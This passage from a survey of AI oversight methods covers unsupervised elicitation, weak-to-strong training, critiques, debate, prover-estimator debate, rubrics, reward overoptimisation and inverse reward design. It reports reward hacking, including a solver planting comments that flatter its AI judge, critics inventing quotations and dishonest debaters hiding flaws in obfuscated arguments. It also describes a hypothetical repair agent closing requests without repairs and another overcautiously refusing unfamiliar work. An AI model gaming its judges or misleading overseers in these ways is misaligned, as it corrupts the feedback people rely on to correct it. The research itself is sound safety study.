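To try ICM on a larger scale, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They described the target in one sentence: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train a reward model. The responses were too long to put hundreds of them in one prompt, so the researchers divided the data into parts. They fine-tuned the model on all but one part, had it relabel the part left out, and repeated this for the other parts.

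For comparison, they trained another reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant on a mixture of mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks.

The two assistants received similar scores on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for tasks with definite answers. They also tested the reward models directly. The one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM, but a reward model trained on only 512 human labels did 6% worse than the ICM-trained one.

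These scores don't establish that people would like the two assistants equally. They came from a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, which may have made some of the same mistakes as the reward model that ICM produced. The target sentence also lists three values without specifying how to weigh them. If a helpful response is slightly risky, ICM's label depends on how the pretrained model resolves the conflict. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write more detailed principles for ICM to apply, but say people would still have to check whether the model interprets them as intended.

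### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

ICM discards the supervisor's own labels. If they contain useful information, it might be better to train on them and hope that the model learns what she meant without copying her mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a small model in place of a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

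PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the result with correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues had some reason to expect the student to outperform its supervisor. A model that can write complicated code should have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so weak labels might be enough to bring out that knowledge. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. The result improved when training also rewarded the student for confident predictions, even if they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly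 80%.

Students did much worse at reward modelling. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The results are from 2023 and used older models, but reward modelling is the task closest to value learning.

The supervisor provides all the labels in this approach, but the researchers needed correct labels to calculate the PGR. They would also have needed them to decide when to stop training. A student much larger than its supervisor often improved at first, then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling, but nobody can identify that moment from the weak labels alone.

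### Errors that the student can copy

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 reports as sound or unsound and gets 300 wrong. If the errors are random, the student can't predict which labels are wrong, so with enough data the errors average out and the student can become more accurate than the supervisor. If the supervisor instead mislabels the 300 longest reports, the labels are just as accurate overall, but a student that reverses its judgment for those reports fits all 1,000 labels, while a student that judges every report correctly fits only 700.

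Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of label errors at the same error rate. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors followed a rule they could easily reproduce. When the errors were in the labels of the longest prompts, students began copying these errors sooner.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt that gave away the weak supervisor's answer. The students learned to do almost nothing but imitate the supervisor, and their average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Rewarding confidence raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to about 0.05 in this test.

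In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Language models are trained on huge amounts of human writing but very little that would help them imitate a particular small model, so human errors may be much easier for them to reproduce.

Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how useful a supervisor's labels are. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses this mathematically for students with several weak supervisors. The student filters out some of each supervisor's errors and inherits others, which can change how much weight each supervisor should have. A less accurate supervisor can be the better choice if the student doesn't inherit her errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that weak supervisors and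 the examples they label often share systematic biases. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident, which helps only if the student isn't confidently repeating the bias.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Students can also appear to succeed because the test resembles their training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), students often did worse than their weak supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. The paper's proposed remedy trains the student with several supervisors while learning how much weight to give each. In tests that included preferences as well as images and text, it did more than 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data.

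In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 2 billion. They trained each student and supervisor on one dataset of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested both on other datasets about the same subject. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on but by only 0.52 points on another.

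Another student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on familiar data but negative transfer to a different dataset. A PGR that high means the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was less than a tenth of the student's gain, so the ratio is no longer a useful measure of success.

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the student away from the general knowledge it had before, so they penalise changes to the student's internal activations. In one case this increased the student's advantage over its supervisor on unfamiliar data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

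Some of these failures may not be mistakes. The datasets come from different people who followed different instructions, so a student could judge helpfulness as the people who taught its supervisor intended and still disagree with the labels elsewhere. The accuracy figures don't distinguish such a student from one that has learned a superficial feature of its training data.

### When the wrong concept is easier to find

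In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried distractions that are more likely to occur in practice than the random words "banana" and "shed". They tested CCS, other probes and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels. They did not test ICM itself or weak-to-strong training. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, which train a probe on labelled examples of a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers, in the hope that it will work on harder questions.

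In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem, but the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the character's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model than the other features.

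Another test used the methods to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. For all the methods except one type of combined probe, the labels matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched the facts. When the methods were used to label political leaning, they worked as intended. The supervisor controls little in these methods besides the choice of concept, and here that choice had too little effect on the labels.

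The mix of training examples can also matter. If an AI system rarely does anything harmful, unlabelled records of its behaviour will contain few or no harmful examples. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of computer commands, at least 99% of which were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where chance is 50%. No method that learned from these sequences scored above 75%. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For at least some models, a few reliable labels from an unrelated task can therefore be more useful than many unlabelled examples from the target task.

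Combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard methods, or combining several probes, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues could tell this because they had the correct answers. Someone using the same methods to look for crimes that people wouldn't notice would have no answers to check against, and might learn of a failure only from its consequences.

Their last test mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen. They wanted a method to score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political claims in between. The unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods instead gave the political claims scores nearly as extreme as those for the solutions, even when they did well on the mathematics. If the pension fund used such a method to judge whether cheaper electricity should outweigh damage to the mining region, it might get a confident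 label even if the analysts had no settled view on the question.

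## Helping the supervisor judge difficult work

Developers can use AI to help the supervisor judge better, instead of drawing a judgment out of the model. They can give her smaller questions to answer, or have another model point out what she missed.

Suppose a transport official asks an AI agent whether her city should charge drivers $10 a day to enter the centre. The agent returns a 200-page analysis of traffic, revenue, air quality and the cost to low-income commuters, and recommends the charge. It predicts that 12,000 drivers will switch to buses, but a survey in the appendix shows that the buses are already full at rush hour. The official would understand the problem at once if someone showed it to her, but she has one day to judge the analysis and will probably miss it.

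### Splitting the work into smaller questions

Task decomposition replaces "Is the recommendation sound?" with questions that a person can answer separately, such as "Does the source support this figure?" and "Do the buses have room for the extra passengers?" The answers combine into a verdict on the whole analysis, and that verdict becomes the agent's reward.

If each question splits into five, and this happens four times, there are 5⁴ = 625 small questions, which would take the official about 31 hours at three minutes each. One remedy is to train a model to answer them as she would. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, explained a repeated version of this, called iterated amplification, on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then solves larger tasks by passing parts of them to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the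 two working together. Each repetition adds another layer of splitting.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a similar idea to produce ratings. The official first rates AI assistants on work she can judge, such as checking whether a source supports a claim, and developers use RLHF to train the assistants on her ratings. She then rates policy analyses with the assistants' help, and those ratings provide the reward function for the agent that writes the analyses. This works only if judging the assistants' work is easier for her than judging the analyses alone. If the assistants learn to satisfy her instead of checking the sources, their errors affect every rating they help with.

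These methods also need parts that people can judge separately. Suppose the revenue chapter assumes that the charge will cut traffic by 5%, while the air-quality chapter assumes 20%. Either figure might be reasonable, so someone who reads one chapter at a time could approve both. Someone has to compare the chapters to catch the conflict, and 20 chapters make 190 pairs. Small errors also accumulate. If the recommendation depends on 50 claims and the official has an independent 99% chance of judging each one correctly, her chance of getting all 50 right is only about 60%.

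### Critiques written by a model

A critic model reads the whole analysis and lists its flaws. For example, it might write that the analysis puts 12,000 drivers on buses on page 31, but shows on page 174 that those buses are full. The official checks both pages and rates the analysis. Her rating becomes the agent's reward, and the critic can also earn a reward for flaws she confirms. The method depends on her recognising a flaw once the critic points to it. She can do that for the buses, but perhaps not for a statistical error that takes a year of training to understand.

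Earlier studies found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invent problems, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

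| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairings was more accurate than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. But the pattern suggests that developers should check whether a critic is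 more accurate than the judge before relying on it.

People can also trust an assistant too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

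The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the 280 difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than they would have alone. When a majority vote of the raters who saw the evidence decided the difficult sentences, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. Similarly, the official might do better with the two page numbers than with the critic's conclusion that the analysis is unsound.

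As raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them less accurate.

### Debate between two agents

A critic may miss a flaw or invent one, and the supervisor may be unable to tell. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second agent answer the critic. The two agents play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave more true and useful information.

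In the policy example, one agent defends the recommendation and the other attacks it. The attacker says the buses are full. The defender replies the city will buy 60 more, and the attacker says the budget has no money for them. The official now has to check only one line of the budget. If she finds no money there, the attacker wins and the defender loses reward for its recommendation. This teaches the agents honesty only if honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones.

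In principle, debate can cover an argument too long for the supervisor to read. If the argument has 1,024 steps, the agents can split them into halves, choose the disputed half and split it again. After ten rounds, the supervisor has only one step to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that very few human judgments can be enough even for complex tasks. But the halving works only if an honest agent can tell which half contains the flaw.

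In early experiments, debate often helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but it helped less reliably when the judge could see everything. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges without expertise chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic.

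The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a consultancy baseline, where one AI argued for one of the statements, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the debate judges ended up only slightly better than chance, and they had started about ten points below the consultancy group. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise they measured there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

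The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. When similar AI judges deliberated as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Honest arguments therefore don't have a dependable advantage with every judge. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts were no more accurate than unassisted raters.

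### Training agents on the outcome of debates

A judge that does well on a fixed set of arguments may do worse once agents learn to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted on each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of those votes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

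Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

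The critic did not stay honest by itself. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, but Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in tests without training. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but the critic improved only slowly.

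### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest agent can also exploit the way debates split an argument into parts. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They call this an obfuscated argument.

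Their simplest example comes from number theory. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest agent can claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest agent can't tell which without finding a factor. Splitting the range further doesn't help, because the honest agent still has to guess which claim is false.

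In the policy analysis, the agent could support its recommendation with 1,000 small claims about streets, bus routes and groups of commuters. Both agents may know from other cities that the forecast is far too optimistic, but not know which claim is wrong. If only one claim is false, checking 50 at random gives the official a 5% chance of finding it. An honest analysis with 1,000 true claims would look almost the same to her, because in both cases one agent says the argument probably has a flaw but can't identify one.

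She can't just side with the agent that says this, because it could say the same about every long argument. The agents could write out their complete arguments in steps that people can check, so nobody has to guess where to look. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the checkable version may be too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

### How prover-estimator debate responds

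Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second agent has to do. Instead of finding the flaw, it only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. The prover states a conclusion, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover splits the conclusion into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
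3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, about right or too high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

At the last step, the prover's reward is

a × (y − p),

where p is the estimator's probability and y is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. The estimator gets the opposite reward. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with one another. The prover also gets an initial reward that depends on how probable the estimator considers its conclusion.

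Suppose the recommendation is right only if ten subclaims are all true, but exactly one is false and neither agent knows which. The estimator labels the recommendation wrong and assigns each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. These answers are consistent, because each subclaim has a one in ten chance of being false. If the prover challenges one of these probabilities as too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the obfuscation doesn't help it.

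But if all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can give the same probabilities. It is completely wrong about the recommendation, yet the honest prover gains only 0.1 by challenging a subclaim. If the argument splits into ten twice more, the estimator can make the same error while giving each final subclaim a probability of 99.9%, which is wrong by only 0.001.

The main theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where a small ρ means a robust argument. For the ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because an error probability of 0.1 for each can make the conclusion certainly false. By contrast, suppose the conclusion is that most of 12 studies found that charges reduce traffic, and eight of them did. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong for the conclusion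 to be false. For it to be certainly false, each of the eight would need an error probability of at least 1/4, so ρ is 4.

If the prover can also answer every subclaim correctly, it can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. If the prover is dishonest, the theorem guarantees that some estimator can keep its average reward close to a limit that falls with its accuracy. The computation this estimator needs grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

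An unstable argument makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the estimator can still defeat a false conclusion. However, the official may have to reject a correct analysis if the only available argument for it is unstable, even if both agents know that the analysis is correct. The theorem also assumes that the official's final judgments are correct. If she makes a systematic mistake about the small claims, the agents learn to match it. Experiments are still needed to find out whether language models would learn the intended strategies in practice, because the proof does not cover this.

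### Rubrics and principles

The official could also write down what a good analysis should contain and have a model check each point, as with the rubrics described earlier. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking a response against a known answer as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. When there is no known answer, someone has to choose the criteria.

Suppose the official writes this rubric to compare two analyses of the charge:

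| Criterion | Weight | Analysis A | Analysis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a source for every traffic figure | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the effect on air quality | 4 | Yes | No |
| Addresses the cost to low-income commuters | 2 | One sentence | A full chapter |

If one sentence isn't enough to meet the third criterion, A scores (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8 and B scores (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6. Swapping the last two weights reverses the scores. If the judge accepts the single sentence, A gets a perfect score with either set of weights. No criterion covers bus capacity, so neither analysis loses points for the mistake that makes the forecast wrong.

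The label is therefore still missing, and someone must instead decide which criteria to include, how to weigh them and what counts as meeting them. Other people can read those decisions and object to them, which is an advantage. However, the official may not be the one who makes these decisions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one method that collects the criteria for each question from web pages.

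Principles leave more to interpretation. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses using a list of written principles, and its choices replace some human comparisons in training. One principle for the policy analysis might be "Prefer the recommendation that is fairer to residents". A judge could take this to mean the same charge for everyone or a charge that rises with income. The two readings favour different recommendations, and the official may not have noticed that her principle allows both.

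Using a better judge or several judges doesn't remove these problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and found that stronger judges were less biased towards length than weaker ones, but still biased. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge called Jev confidently disagreed with the reference label. The median verdict of three LLM judges matched Jev's answer in 82 of them, which is consistent with the earlier tests of panels.

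### Facts with an answer key and values without one

The experiments with debate and assistance used code, puzzles, mathematics and factual statements, for which the researchers had reference answers. Their results are most relevant to the official when she has to decide whether the buses have room, which can change her view of the charge. If the buses are full and she would oppose any charge that leaves people unable to get to work, her original approval was a mistake about a hidden target, and a good critic or debater could help her correct it.

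Whether cleaner air is worth $200 a month from an office cleaner's wages is a value judgment, so two debaters could disagree about it while stating only true facts. If the official has no settled view, she might agree with whichever of them spoke last. Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak at the same time because earlier work had found that judges could be biased towards the second speaker. With a factual question, researchers can count the wrong answers this bias causes. With the wage question, they could repeat the debate in the opposite order to see whether her verdict changes, but if it did, they would have no answer key for working out which verdict was wrong.

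Success on factual tasks is therefore good evidence that a method can help supervisors notice relevant facts, but weak evidence that it improves their judgments of value. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion or flattery. Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed because they are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Even if that is true, we would still have to decide which of the official's two verdicts to use.

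## Acting on a reward function that may be wrong

A reward function will probably contain mistakes, however developers obtain it. Even a rare mistake can do a lot of damage once an agent acts on the function, because a search for the highest score is likely to find the behaviour whose score is too high.

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests, and the agent's developers fit a reward function to managers' ratings of past cases. In 1% of these cases, someone marked the request as resolved without repairing anything. The managers saw only the word "resolved", so the function scores this behaviour 1, although its true value is 0. The function is exact for all other behaviour, the best of which is sending a plumber the same day, worth 0.9. Its average error on the data is only 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, but the optimal policy under this function closes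 every request without a repair, for a regret of 0.9 per case.

If false closures made up only 0.1% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.001, but the regret would still be 0.9. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved more generally, in their 2024 paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that however low the average error is, a reward function with that error can produce a policy with high regret under some realistic data distributions. They found similar problems even when training keeps the policy close to a reference policy, as RLHF usually does.

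They also proved that, for any given data distribution that covers all possible behaviour, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. For example, suppose every kind of behaviour makes up at least 1% of the data. If the average error is 0.0001, no score can be wrong by more than 0.01. At worst, the agent chooses something overrated by 0.01 over something underrated by 0.01, so its regret is at most 0.02. The guarantee is of little use for language models, because they can write so many different replies that almost every one makes up a negligible share of any dataset.

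### Measuring overoptimisation

To measure this effect, researchers need a true reward to compare with the learned one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimised responses against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

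One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far this moves the policy from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gain in gold score was close to

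d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores arises because selecting for high proxy scores favors responses whose errors raised their scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and the true value and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. A response with a proxy score 2 above average then has an expected true value only 1 above average. But this kind of noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that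 there is also another kind of error. The false closures are an example of another kind, because they get the highest proxy scores but have no true value.

In the same experiments, penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty did not let the policy reach a higher gold score at the same distance from its starting point, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

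Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. If true values follow a bell curve, the best of those responses will on average be at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. That is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only 38%. The model also suggests how to set K. It should grow with log M, since a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

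Aouad and colleagues tested this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

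Direct preference optimization and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula from the earlier work also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the problem in methods that select among finished responses.

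### When more optimisation is worse than none

In the invented best-of-n example, too much optimisation only cancels the gains. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when it leads to a much worse outcome than an untrained policy would. An untrained robot will probably just fall over, which is useless but safe, whereas a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

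Their argument concerns how much information the reward function must contain. Take the simplest case, in which outcomes are either safe or unsafe. Let u be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the required chance of a safe result, and p the chance that any particular outcome is attainable. The reward function must then carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward, where

D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

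If u is 1% and v is 50%, D is about 2.3 bits. The function needs at least D/p bits, because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be attainable and it therefore has to be right about many alternatives. If p is one in a billion, that is at least 2.3 billion bits, and a comparison between two options supplies at most one bit.

The calculation assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number of bits needed could still be enormous. But the extension allows no generalisation between groups, so it doesn't establish how much information a real reward model needs.

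They also prove that, however little information the designers can provide, some reward function based on it can improve on the untrained policies. This requires that some of those policies are better than others and that optimisation keeps the agent close enough to them. The designers still have to find that function and the right amount of optimisation.

### Choosing for the worst reward function that fits

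An agent could also take into account that many reward functions fit the feedback, for the reasons given earlier. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the option x whose largest possible loss is smallest:

minimise over x the maximum over R of L(R, x),

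where R ranges over all the reward functions that fit and L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x if R is correct.

In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, a system has to estimate how strongly Alice prefers driving down the right of a road to driving down the left, given the objects she would pass on each side. The true value is 0.39. The system has six pieces of feedback, and the reward functions that fit this feedback imply values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust choice is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary compatible function could be wrong by 1.64. This halves the worst possible error, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which side Alice prefers. They acknowledge that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large, in which case designers need more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

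When the choice is between actions, the loss can be regret. Suppose a tenant with a leaking pipe is out, and two reward functions fit everything the repair agent has learned about privacy:

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Let the plumber in with a master key | 10 | −5 |
| Make an appointment | 4 | 4 |

Using the key has a regret of 0 under the first function and 9 under the second. Making an appointment has a regret of 6 under the first and 0 under the second. The robust agent therefore makes an appointment, which earns 6 less reward than using the key if the tenant would have been happy for the plumber to come in. It does this even if the first function is 99% likely to be right, although using the key then has an expected reward of 9.85.

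Maximising the worst reward instead of minimising the worst regret would be less reliable here. Adding 20 to both numbers in the second column doesn't change which action scores higher under that reward function, or by how much. But the lowest reward would then be 10 for using the key and 4 for the appointment, so the agent would use the key. Regret avoids this problem because it compares actions under the same reward function.

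The answer also depends on which reward functions the designers include. If they add one under which both options are disastrous and only leaving the tenant alone is acceptable, the agent may let the pipe leak. If they leave out the true function, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Treating a written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) narrows the set of possible reward functions by treating the one the designers wrote as evidence about the true one. It does this because designers usually have particular situations in mind and adjust the function until the agent behaves well in them. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers are likely to choose a function if it leads to behaviour with high true value in the training environment.

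Suppose the housing association's developers write a reward function for modern flats and later use the agent in older buildings, where some walls contain asbestos. The function has no penalty for drilling into asbestos, so an agent that took it literally would drill. An agent using inverse reward design considers what the developers would have written if asbestos mattered a great deal. Since the modern flats contain no asbestos, they could have written the same function whatever they thought about it. The function is therefore no evidence that drilling is safe, and the agent remains as uncertain about asbestos as it was before.

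Uncertainty about the reward may not be enough to stop an agent from taking a harmful action. If the agent estimates that drilling into asbestos is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, the average is zero, and a small benefit from the repair would be enough to make it drill. The method therefore adds risk-averse planning, which avoids actions whose value varies widely between plausible reward functions. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a system can do this by maximising the worst-case reward or by comparing each state with a baseline. Using a baseline helps when reward functions contain arbitrary constants, because adding 20 to every score, including the baseline's, leaves the differences unchanged.

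This method makes the agent wary of anything new, whether or not it is dangerous. The modern flats might not have had heat pumps either, so the agent could refuse to repair one for the same reason that it refuses to drill into asbestos. The method also requires information about which situations the designers considered. If the agent wrongly believes that the designers tested the reward function in old buildings, it will take the missing penalty as evidence that asbestos is harmless.

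### Staying close to trusted behaviour

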